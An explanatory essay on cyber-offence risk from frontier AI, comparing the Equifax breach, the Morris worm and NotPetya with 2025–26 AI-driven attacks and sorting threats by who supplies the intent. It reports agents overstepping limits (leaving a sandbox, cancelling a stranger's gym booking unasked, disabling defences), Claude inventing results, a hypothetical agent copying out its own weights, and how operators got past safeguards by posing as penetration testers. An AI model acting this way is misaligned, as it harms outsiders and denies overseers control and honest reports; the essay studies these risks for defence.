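# Cyber-offence risks of frontier AI models, and what misalignment and weak control add to them

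## How network attacks work and where an AI model enters

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can write software, look for flaws in it and operate a computer by typing commands. Attackers need the same skills. Such a model therefore poses two kinds of cyber-offence risk. A person may use it to attack somebody, or the model may attack a system while doing another job. For a long time, security specialists had reason to worry only about the person. Then in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, discuss that intrusion alongside several others from the same year in which AI agents did things to outsiders that no user had asked for.

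What a model adds is easiest to judge against an attack in which no AI took part.

### One ordinary intrusion

In 2017, intruders broke into Equifax, one of the three large US credit reporting companies, and accessed the personal records of at least 145.5 million people. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the attack step by step.

On 8 March 2017 a government warning team publicly warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a common toolkit for web applications. The flaw let an outsider run commands on a server that used an affected version. Two days later unknown people were scanning Equifax's systems for it, a stage called reconnaissance, and they found it on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They then used an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to do what the system should forbid. They confirmed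 that they could run commands but took nothing. A patch already existed, and Equifax was installing it on other machines. The flaw was therefore not a zero-day, which is a flaw still unknown to those who could fix it.

The theft started on 13 May. Equifax describes it as a separate incident, so the attackers may not have been the people who probed the system in March. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018), they left web shells on the server (small programs that give an outsider remote control) and found an unencrypted file of usernames and passwords. Such credentials let an intruder log in as a legitimate user. The dispute website used three databases, but the stolen credentials gave the attackers access to 48 unrelated ones. This is lateral movement, going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network. The attackers ran about 9,000 queries,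 some of which returned personal data. They sent the data out in small portions over encrypted connections that looked like ordinary web traffic, and Equifax took 76 days to notice.

The attackers needed a software flaw only to get in. After that they used passwords and access rights that the company itself had created, which is common. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) found that weaknesses in identity, such as stolen passwords and login tokens, played a material part in nearly 90% of the firm's investigations. That figure counts weaknesses at any stage of an attack. Stolen credentials account for a much smaller share of first entries in cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. SecurityWeek reports that attackers first got in through exploits in 32% of those cases and through stolen credentials in 9%. Both firms' figures cover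 only the victims who hired them.

### The standard defences and what they take for granted

Four defences should have stopped the Equifax attackers, and the company had some version of most of them.

Patching means installing fixes before somebody uses the flaw. Equifax circulated the warning about Struts, but its mailing list was out of date, so the warning never reached the people responsible for the dispute website. A scan a week later also missed the flaw. Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access the job requires. At Equifax, a file of readable passwords made wider access possible, and no rule limited how many queries one account could run. Segmentation divides a network so that unrelated systems cannot communicate, and Equifax had not segmented its databases. For detection, the company had a device that inspected network traffic, but the device's digital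 certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, so it did not inspect encrypted traffic. When an administrator renewed the certificate on 29 July, signs of an intrusion appeared. Equifax responded quickly, blocking several internet addresses and taking the website offline the next day. GAO got most of this information from Equifax officials and did not test the company's controls.

The advice has hardly changed since. In June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly told organisations to expose fewer systems, patch faster, replace old software, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. They wrote that these steps "are not new, but are now urgent", because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. They also warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of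 date in months.

No organisation has perfect defences, but most have got by with imperfect ones, partly because defenders outnumber attackers and attacks take time. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, includes both points among nine arguments from the literature that cyber conflict favours the defender, and also lists nine that it favours the attacker.

Skilled attackers have been scarce. In Lohn's survey of attackers, states have some of the most advanced capabilities and criminal groups can be large and competent, but terrorists, political activists and thrill seekers have mostly had little technical ability. A small firm could assume that the people able to get past decent security were busy with other targets. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies expect AI to lower both the cost of a sophisticated operation and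 the expertise it requires.

Attackers have also worked at human speed, which gives defenders time to read an alert and test a patch, but they were already getting faster. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at an estimated minus seven days, meaning that attackers routinely use flaws before there is a patch to install. In the fastest cases that Palo Alto Networks investigated, attackers went from first access to theft in 72 minutes. SecurityWeek reports that among criminals who break in and pass the access to another group, the median time to the handoff fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Not all of this is due to AI. Mandiant's researchers attribute the 22 seconds to closer cooperation between the groups and automated delivery of malware, neither of which needs a language model. But AI could widen the gap between attackers and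 defenders. The National Academies point out that scanning and flaw-hunting are easy to speed up, whereas checking alerts, coordinating teams and deploying patches without breaking anything are not.

Criminals usually want money, activists want publicity for a cause, and states have their own objectives, so a defender can ask who would want what it has. An AI agent that breaks into a machine because it can't finish its task otherwise fits none of these types, and its victim may have nothing that anyone wants.

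Deterrence was already the weakest of these assumptions. Lohn notes that states differ in how far they yield to diplomatic pressure and that criminals often live in countries that shield them from their foreign victims. Still, some attackers hold back for fear of the consequences. But courts cannot jail a program, so any pressure has to fall on the company that developed it or the person who ran it.

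### From model to agent

By itself a model takes in text and produces text. To act on a computer it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. The harness passes the model's output to, say, a command line, hands back the result, and repeats. A model that runs in such a loop, and so can act over many steps, is an agent. (Lu and Bengio separate a "scaffold", which plans and proposes actions, from the harness proper, which governs tools, permissions and network connections. In ordinary use the one word covers both.)

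An agent carrying out the Equifax intrusion would scan, read the result, try an exploit, search the files it could now open, and use any passwords it found to try to log in to the next machine. Each step is a short typed command whose result the model can read. Researchers measure how far agents get on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. The best models now complete some of these without human help.

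Developers try to contain these abilities both in testing and in public use. They test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to prevent an agent's actions from having outside effects. OpenAI's agents nevertheless left their sandbox through the service that supplied it with software packages. Cyber safeguards for public use include training the model to refuse requests for help with an attack, running classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and restricting who may use the most dangerous functions. None of these measures is certain to work, because, as the National Academies observe, generative models come without clear guarantees about their behaviour and even experts cannot always predict it.

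### Misalignment and control

A model is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developer and user did not intend. Control is the set of limits, monitoring and stopping mechanisms that keep a model within bounds, whatever its goals. The two are distinct, but people often confuse them because a disaster usually involves failures of both.

In August 2026 an Australian identified in the press only as Andrew told the broadcaster ABC about an agent he had set up with OpenClaw, a free harness, running on Anthropic's model Claude. He was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked the agent whether he could move up. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* says the agent found that the booking system did not check whether users were cancelling their own reservations. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the first person on the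 list, which moved Andrew up to third. When he asked the agent to undo the cancellation, it replied, "bad news — I can't add them back". He then had it write to the software supplier about the flaw, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*. The story is based on Andrew's account, and no police force or regulator has publicly described the incident as an attack.

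Andrew had asked a question, and the agent responded by taking an action he did not want, which is a small and familiar kind of misalignment. Control also failed, because the gym's system accepted a cancellation from a stranger and nothing in Andrew's set-up made the agent wait for his approval before taking a step it could not reverse.

Somebody lost a place in the queue only because the agent was misaligned and the booking system lacked a control. If the system had checked whose reservation it was, the equally misaligned agent would still have tried to remove somebody, but it would have got an error message. Nobody would have lost a place without that check either, if the agent had noticed it was missing, told Andrew and left the queue alone.

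So a long period without incidents is poor evidence that a model is well aligned, because the limits alone may have prevented them. Lu and Bengio use the same distinction to sort the failures of 2026 into those of the model and those of the system around it, though they class several as both.

### Who supplies the intent

A threat model describes who or what may attack, with what means and aims, and against what. The usual threat model for AI and cyber attacks has two branches. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adopts these from Google and calls them "uplift" and "autonomy". Under uplift, AI works with human attackers, making existing ones more efficient and enabling people who lacked the skill to attack. Under autonomy, AI is the main operator and carries out the attack from reconnaissance to the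 final objective. The report tests uplift with separate hacking puzzles that each require one technical skill, and autonomy with whole attacks in a realistic environment.

The division is useful, but it is a division by labour. It sorts attacks by how much of the work the machine does, and on both branches somebody wants the attack to happen: the advantage of autonomy, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is that it simplifies the work of the "malicious user". Andrew was not a malicious user. His case has no place on either branch, and neither has the Hugging Face intrusion. (Their report does examine deception and self-replication in other chapters. The gap is in how it frames cyber offence.)

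Other sources also focus on attackers who use AI. TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk* quotes an industry description of the uplift that "threat actors" might get. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, defines the problem of AI as an attacker in terms of systems that act at an attacker's direction, and adds in a note that most of the work would also help if a model began to attack without such direction. That case deserves more than a note, because the agenda also reports research in which agents on harmless tasks met obstacles and then exploited flaws, disabled security defences and bypassed tools that keep data from leaving a network. Instructions to be creative, handle errors and make sure the task gets done could be enough to cause this.

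Sorting by intent as well as by labour gives four threat models.

| Threat model | Who supplies the intent | Who supplies the skill | Defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted attack: a person carries out the attack and a model helps | The person | The person, with the model filling gaps | Cyber safeguards |
| Delegated attack: a person chooses the target and an agent does most of the work | The person | Mostly the agent | Cyber safeguards, and monitoring of accounts for signs of a running attack |
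| Unrequested attack: an agent attacks a system that nobody instructed or authorised it to attack | No person; the attack grows out of the agent's way of pursuing its task | The agent | Better alignment; sandboxes, narrow permissions and monitoring of the agent |
| Lasting loss of control: people can no longer stop or correct a model, and cannot soon regain the ability | The model, whatever first set it on its course | The model | Measures that work beforehand: alignment, guarded weights, monitoring inside the developer's own network |

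The target's own patching and segmentation help against all four, since a closed hole is closed to everyone.

The line between assisted and delegated attacks is blurred, and an attacker may move between them in an afternoon. It is harder to classify a case in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or file that someone else's agent will read. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which also sorts threats by the source of the harmful intent, separates this case from that of the malicious user, because the user and the request are both innocent and an adversary chooses the planted text to maximise the chance that the agent does what the adversary wants. But a person still wants the harm and leaves the work to an agent, so if that work is an attack on a target the adversary chose, it is a delegated attack carried out by a hijacked agent.

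The same paper has a category for users who do not realise that their instruction will do harm where the agent carries it out. This is close to an unrequested attack, but in these cases the instruction itself is dangerous and the agent should notice that. Andrew's question was harmless on any reading, and the danger came from the method the agent chose.

This is why cyber safeguards do so little against unrequested attacks. A classifier that checks requests for malicious intent will detect none in a question about a gym class. One that monitors the agent's actions has a better chance, but it must determine whether a routine cancellation belongs to the right person. The law has a similar difficulty. International Business Times UK names three Australian offences that might cover what happened at the gym, and each requires proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised.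 Andrew says he knew nothing of it until it was done. The closest match for such an agent in older lists of attacker types is probably Lohn's "insider", a category that includes well-meaning people with legitimate access who make damaging errors. Organisations limit what insiders can reach and record what they do, without assuming they are enemies, and the same approach suits agents.

An unrequested attack can be over in a minute if somebody notices and stops the process, but lasting loss of control begins when stopping it no longer works. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside effective control when it is very difficult or impossible to regain. The framework scores a model on misaligned motive, capability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplies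 the three scores, so a model with almost none of one gets a low total however high the others are. Multiplying the scores is a design choice, but it correctly reflects that neither bad aims nor great skill is enough while monitoring still works.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent inside a developer's research network that gets itself more computing power through requests that look legitimate, then uses compromised credentials to copy its own weights to an outside cloud service. The agent takes its weights much as the attackers took data in the 2017 breach, by using someone else's credentials and moving it out of the network unnoticed.

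### When the weights are out

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines. This matters most for assisted and delegated attacks, where the user is the adversary and the developer relies mainly on its cyber safeguards to prevent misuse. Classifiers and access rules run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a copy running elsewhere. The model's tendency to refuse is in the weights themselves, but someone who holds the weights can remove it with further training. The developer also can't monitor the copy, close an account or recall the file, so only the target's defences remain to stop an attack.

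Model weights can reach attackers through release or theft. Many developers publish their weights. Liu and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, showing that openly released models handled about a third of its traffic in late 2025. The figure covers only one marketplace and includes all uses, nearly all of them presumably harmless, but it shows that safeguards at the big companies cover only part of what people run. A developer that plans to publish weights can test the model first and hold it back if it seems too dangerous. A thief may well target a model that was held back for that reason. An expert interviewed by CNN (2026) expected rivals of the United States to mine any leaked American models to "supercharge their own cyber weapons systems". The National Academies think that controlled access and limits on distribution may slow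 the spread of offensive capability and buy time, but are unlikely to last.

Removing safeguards matters less for unrequested attacks, since an operator who does not want an attack has no reason to remove them. Such an operator may still fail to supervise the agent. Andrew's model came from Anthropic with its safeguards in place, but it ran in a harness that anyone can download. Only Andrew was in a position to stop the agent, and he learned of the attack when the agent told him.

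## The Morris worm and NotPetya, which spread beyond their makers' control

Andrew's agent did something he didn't want, as other programs had done to people long before AI models could act on a computer. The best-known examples are worms, which run by themselves and copy themselves from machine to machine. The Morris worm, released by a student in 1988, jammed computers across the United States. NotPetya, which several governments blame on the Russian military, spread beyond Ukraine in 2017 and cost companies elsewhere billions of dollars. A sceptic might say that AI agents are only a new kind of worm, in which case defenders already know most of what they need to know about them.

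### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal ruling in his criminal case, he wanted to show how poor internet security was. He meant his program to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice. On 2 November he released it from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

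*The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) describes how the Morris worm spread, based on versions of the program that other people had translated back into readable code. The worm had four ways into a machine. It exploited a flaw in a mail program and another in a program for looking up users, it guessed passwords, and it used lists in which people had named other machines that could log in without a password. Once inside, it collected the names of more machines from local files, shuffled them and tried to infect those machines, so Morris did not choose particular victims. The worm ran on only two makes of computer, but both were common at universities and research laboratories.

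A single copy did little harm. To limit the number of copies on a machine, a new copy checked whether another was already running there, and if so the two exchanged random numbers to determine which would quit. Morris worried that administrators would defeat the worm by running a fake copy that made the real ones quit. So one time in seven, at random, a new copy skipped the check and never took part in one again. This is Spafford's account, and it is probably the accurate one because he examined the code. The Second Circuit says instead that the worm duplicated itself every seventh time a machine responded that it already had a copy.

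About one in seven copies was set to stay for good, and nothing limited how many copies arrived. A machine at the University of Chicago logged over 225 infection attempts in one night. Had they all succeeded, about 32 copies would have stayed, each sending out more. Morris had underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. He had also counted on people shutting their computers down every week or two, which would have cleared the copies out, but the machines filled up within hours. Princeton's main machine crashed, and at the University of Utah the load on one machine (roughly, the number of processes waiting to run) rose to 100, compared with a normal level below 10 at that time of night.

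*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) calls the one-in-seven rule "likely the primary cause" of the overload. The check Morris had built in to limit the number of copies was also faulty. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis from MIT, found that copies arriving within seconds of one another could all get past it. On a slow machine the exchange of numbers timed out and both copies kept running, which slowed the machine further and made the next check more likely to fail. Even when the exchange worked, the losing copy went on guessing passwords for a while before it quit.

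Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) explains that there was no official estimate, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. The press figure of 6,000 reportedly came from somebody taking an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines were infected and applying it to the roughly 60,000 machines on the internet, though MIT may not have been typical. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 more accurate. Spafford first put the share at less than 5%, or under 3,000 machines, but his 2003 retrospective, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, gives 3,000 to 6,000. Estimates of the cost are even less precise, with the Harvard researcher's ranging from $100,000 to $10 million. The worm destroyed no data, though experts told GAO that with slight changes it could have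 erased files.

Morris could not stop the worm once he had released it because, as Spafford points out, the code had no mechanism for halting the spread. When he saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping it. The network was so clogged that the message took more than a day to get through, and programmers at the universities had to stop the worm themselves.

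Berkeley sent out a first patch, for the mail program, before six the next morning, but that afternoon staff at Purdue found that the worm had reinfected patched machines by another route. Many sites had meanwhile shut off their mail. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake, because it left the other routes open and delayed messages explaining the fixes, in some cases by as much as twenty hours. Whichever route it took, the worm tried to write a file under a particular name, and Purdue found that an empty directory with the same name prevented infection. By the evening of 4 November most sites were rid of the worm.

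### NotPetya

NotPetya began as a deliberate attack on Ukraine, where many businesses filed their taxes with an accounting program called M.E.Doc. Attackers broke into the company that made it and used its update system to plant a backdoor, a hidden means of access, on customers' computers. On 27 June 2017 they used that access to release the worm. The standard advice to install updates promptly did not protect these customers, because the backdoor came in an update from a supplier they trusted.

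NotPetya spread within a network by using exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency, for flaws that Microsoft had patched in March. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. An administrator's password taken from one unpatched computer could therefore give it access to hundreds of patched ones. The program encrypted the disks and displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no workable way to restore the data of victims who paid. Researchers soon concluded that it was a destructive tool disguised as ransomware.

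NotPetya reached foreign companies through their Ukrainian operations. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Odesa office, which was enough to let NotPetya in. It spread through Maersk's worldwide network and stopped work at ports on several continents. It also hit the drug maker Merck, FedEx's European subsidiary TNT Express, the food company Mondelez, and companies in Russia, including the oil producer Rosneft.

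The usual figure for NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg. Companies' own figures are firmer, but they cover only their own losses and vary with what is counted. Maersk put its loss at $250 million to $300 million. Greenberg reports a loss of about $870 million for Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers.

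Ukraine's security service blamed Russia's security services for NotPetya on 1 July 2017, four days after the attack. In February 2018 the British government said that the Russian military was almost certainly responsible, and the United States and other allies also blamed Russia. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia has denied involvement.

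Sources disagree on whether the attackers wanted the damage outside Ukraine. The British statement named Ukrainian finance, energy and government as the main targets and blamed the wider spread on the program's indiscriminate design. The losses at Russian companies fit that reading, as does the worm's searching of networks it was already in rather than the whole internet. But Craig Williams of the security firm Cisco told Greenberg that it was wishful thinking to call the spread an accident. He took it as a warning to anyone doing business in Ukraine. The security firm ESET found that the M.E.Doc backdoor collected the official registration number of each organisation it was in, so the attackers could have known whose computers they had reached and been selective. This doesn't show whether they foresaw Maersk's ports closing, and they may not have cared.

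### What carries over to AI agents

The Morris worm and NotPetya spread to victims their makers had no particular reason to attack, so having no enemies did not protect a company. An attack that an AI model launches without being asked presents defenders with the same problem.

Containment works against both worms and AI agents, because a program can only reach machines that the network lets it reach. Better segmentation would have limited how far NotPetya spread through Maersk from Odesa, and it would restrict an agent too. The response to the Morris worm in 1988 showed that people who disconnect a network need another way to communicate. Patching also helps against worms and agents, but, as NotPetya showed, it doesn't stop a program from using a stolen password that still works.

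Liability for releasing a worm carries over only in part to AI agents. Morris was sentenced to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He argued that he had not meant to stop anyone using their computers, but the Second Circuit held that the statute required intent to access the machines without authorisation, not intent to cause damage. The same reasoning would apply to someone who sends an agent against one company and finds that it has also disabled two others.

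The Morris ruling applies poorly to an attack that an AI agent makes unasked, because nobody intended even the first break-in. The court noted that Congress had wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, and a developer whose agent breaks into a stranger's system during a test could plausibly claim that exclusion. A civil court could still ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The answer would depend on the sandbox, the monitoring and what the developer already knew about the model, and Morris's case offers little guidance on any of these.

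### What does not carry over

The larger difference is that the Morris worm could not learn from failed attacks. Logs at the University of Pennsylvania recorded 210 attempts by the worm over twelve hours against machines that were not vulnerable. Its exploit for the user-lookup program worked on only one of the two makes of computer, and crashed the program on the other. Spafford remarks that a version for the second make would have taken only hours to write, but Morris had not written one and the worm could not write its own.

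An agent in the same position gets the error message back as text and can try to write the missing version. If that fails, it can search for a password instead. The agent in the gym case did this on a small scale when it found a missing check that Andrew didn't know about. The Morris worm had four routes, all fixed before its release, whereas an agent can come up with new ones after release. Agents often get stuck, though, and a network with few flaws and narrow permissions may offer no other way in.

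This changes what defenders can learn by examining the attacking software. Teams at MIT and Berkeley had finished reconstructing the worm's code by the morning of 4 November, about a day and a half after its release. They then knew everything it could do, and could tell people that it had left no hidden damage behind. Investigators can't get a similar list from a model's weights. They can read the record of what an agent did, which is useful, but the next run may go differently. Defenders also can't expect to find a fix like Purdue's empty directory, because an agent that can't write a file under one name can pick another.

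An agent ought to be easier to stop than a worm. Every copy of the Morris worm ran on its victim's machine and needed nothing from Morris after it started, so he had no way to shut it down when he noticed the trouble within hours. An agent has to get each next step from a model, which makes it more flexible than a worm but takes far more computing time. The model usually runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. Cutting the connection to it stops the agent, however many systems the agent has entered, although any ordinary malware it has installed will keep running. The developer can do this only if the model's weights have not leaked and somebody notices that the agent needs to be stopped.

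Investigators of a worm can also expect to find someone who meant to break in. The *New York Times* named Morris within three days. Ukraine accused Russia of planning the NotPetya attack within days, and the British and US governments did the same about eight months later. If investigators trace an attack that nobody asked an AI agent to make, they may find only the person who started the agent, such as an engineer who was running a test or a man who wanted to get into a gym class, and nobody who wanted the result.

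The Morris worm did far too much of what Morris had programmed it to do. A better rule than reinfecting one time in seven would have made it behave more as he intended, though it would still have broken into other people's computers. When an AI agent attacks without being asked, the fault lies in how the model goes about its task, and developers can't fix that by correcting a rule in the code. They have to change the behaviour through training, and limit what the agent can reach until they can rely on that training.

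## Attacks that people delegated to AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Robert Morris had to write every step of his attack before he released it. By the autumn of 2025, an attacker could name a target and leave an agent to work out most of the steps. In a delegated attack like this, a person still intends the break-in, but it takes much less of that person's time, which used to limit how many organisations one attacker could go after.

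### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its coding tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic has "high confidence" in that attribution, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

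The operators built software around Claude Code that broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. The story was plausible because companies pay people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, a service called penetration testing.

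A person began each attack by entering a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and prepared an exploit, and a person then decided whether to use it. Once inside, Claude collected credentials and worked out which services each one opened. People approved using those credentials to move through the network. Claude then searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value, and people made the final decision on what to take. In one example in the report, Claude spent one to four hours on a break-in and the operator spent two to ten minutes. At ten minutes for each four-hour run, one operator could in principle supervise 24 runs at once.

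Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests and from patterns of activity, but it does not explain what counts as a unit of work. People did the rest, which included choosing the targets and deciding whether to break in. Anthropic calls the attack "largely executed without human intervention", which is fair as a description of the labour but understates people's role in the decisions.

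Claude also invented results, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check all its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most of the tools were free penetration-testing programs that any attacker could have downloaded.

Some security researchers doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are the internet addresses, file traces and similar details that let other organisations check for the same intruders. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else does. Anthropic first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. It corrected this the next day to thousands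 of requests, often several per second. The company says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, which may have helped the victims but doesn't let outsiders check the 80 to 90% figure.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publicise the case, since its report also recommends AI for cyber defence. But a company inventing a success story would be unlikely to mention that its model made up credentials. Other firms documented similar operations in 2026, which makes the general picture more credible.

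### Agents that asked for no approval

In May 2026 a Chinese-speaking hacker let an AI agent carry out an attack without requiring human approval at any step. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, learned of it because the agent accidentally made its own files public. *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the hacker sent an instruction through the messaging app Telegram, and that the researchers found no further input from him. The agent, which ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, downloaded a published exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. It listed 84 Langflow servers and found one that looked vulnerable, but that server lacked a setting the exploit needed.

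The agent gave up on Langflow, compared ten product families and settled on n8n, a program for automating office work. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n systems it could find in China, probed roughly 40 and found three running a vulnerable version. One of these had web forms the exploit might have used, but every form required a login. More than 50 further targets had no usable form, and the agent compromised nothing.

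The hacker's manual attacks did better than the agent's, with three successes confirmed by Unit 42. Unit 42 also reported that he ran commands on 11 other servers, which The Hacker News points out is inconsistent with that count. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), Unit 42 called the agent's workflow "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", even though the agent had no victims.

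NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* summarises the findings of the security firm GreyNoise, which reported in September that an attacker had run hundreds of agents against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. The attacker used OpenAI's harness Codex with a DeepSeek model, and got from an empty workspace to running commands on the first victim's system in just under four hours. When the wider campaign began, the attacker compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the total came to at least 395 organisations in 48 countries.

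That month, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers for Google, still had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). On 16 November, GTIG announced that it had now seen such a pipeline used against real targets.

GTIG's evidence came from a staging server, a machine for preparing attacks, which the operator had left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes the multi-agent system that GTIG found there and named exploit_agent. The system connects to several models, some running locally. When a popular web application gets a patch, exploit_agent compares the code before and after, looks for the flaw that the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. It looks for sites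 that have not yet installed the patch. These flaws are not zero-days, because a patch already exists.

The server also held data stolen from victims, and scripts for guessing passwords, installing web shells and deleting those of rival attackers. Records of the victims suggest that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A configuration file contained comments in Russian, though Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* cautions that these do not reliably show where the operator came from.

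GTIG says attackers had automated the discovery and use of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst there, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that the attacker used the automation "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". GTIG has published good evidence that somebody built a system to attack without human approval, but much less evidence of how well it works. NDTV notes that Google gives no number of victims and does not establish that an exploit from this system led to the stolen data. The operator may have got the data some other way, and a comment in the configuration file called the system a "pilot".

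"No human in the loop" means only that nobody approved the individual steps. A person set up exploit_agent, paid for or stole its access to models, and wanted the break-ins. It was still a delegated attack, but without the human approval points of the 2025 campaign.

GTIG judges that such tools "trade stealth for velocity". They generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in the code, so a defender who is watching has a good chance of noticing them. GTIG expects the tools to improve, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports GTIG's forecast of sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. The forecast may be right, but Google has a commercial interest in it, since its announcement of the findings, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, also advertises its own defensive product.

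### ARTEX, an attack framework anyone could download

Attackers who lack the skill to build something like exploit_agent can use published tools instead. In July 2026, a developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free penetration-testing framework that directs several AI agents. It doesn't include a model, so users connect it to one they choose.

On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and many other kinds of organisation. According to the alert, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, in some intrusions attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also said that ARTEX let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and let small groups run several campaigns at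 once. It was especially good at finding systems that companies tend to neglect, such as supplier portals, old services and sales-support tools.

In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people. The alert also describes a compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup customers. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the compromise gave attackers access to more than 2,250 further customer environments, but according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, that number refers to attempted sign-ins, and the number of breaches is unknown. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, one user of the tool, a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda, breached about 140 targets in 11 days (The Vanguard USA, *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*).

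Nobody knows how many criminals use ARTEX. The security company Censys found 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX control panel, and about 10% of them also ran another common attack tool, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*. The rest may include honest testers. Such a scan also misses private installations. Autumn-27 denied any part in the attacks and withdrew the code on 8 October, but by then other people had copies, and somebody was selling a commercial version.

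### Stolen access to models

Agents use a lot of computing power, and in September GTIG named the cost of good models as one of the main barriers for attackers. Attackers can avoid this cost by running models at a company's expense, which is called "LLMjacking". They either break into the company's cloud account or use a stolen key, a long string of characters that identifies the company to an AI provider over the internet. The provider bills the company for whatever anyone does with that key.

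Mandiant dealt with several such thefts in 2026. Help Net Security reports charges of more than $100,000 in one day in some cases, and $1 million in the worst. Underground shops resell the access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that providers count to measure use.

In October 2026 thieves used ARTEX agents to steal API keys, and used the stolen keys to cover the cost of running the agents. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes what Amazon saw through its decoys, machines set up only to attract attackers. The agents searched for poorly protected AI applications, extracted their keys, tested them and added the ones that worked to a shared pool. Some decoys imitated services that give access to models. The requests that the agents sent to these decoys contained the agents' working notes, so Amazon could read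 how the campaign was organised.

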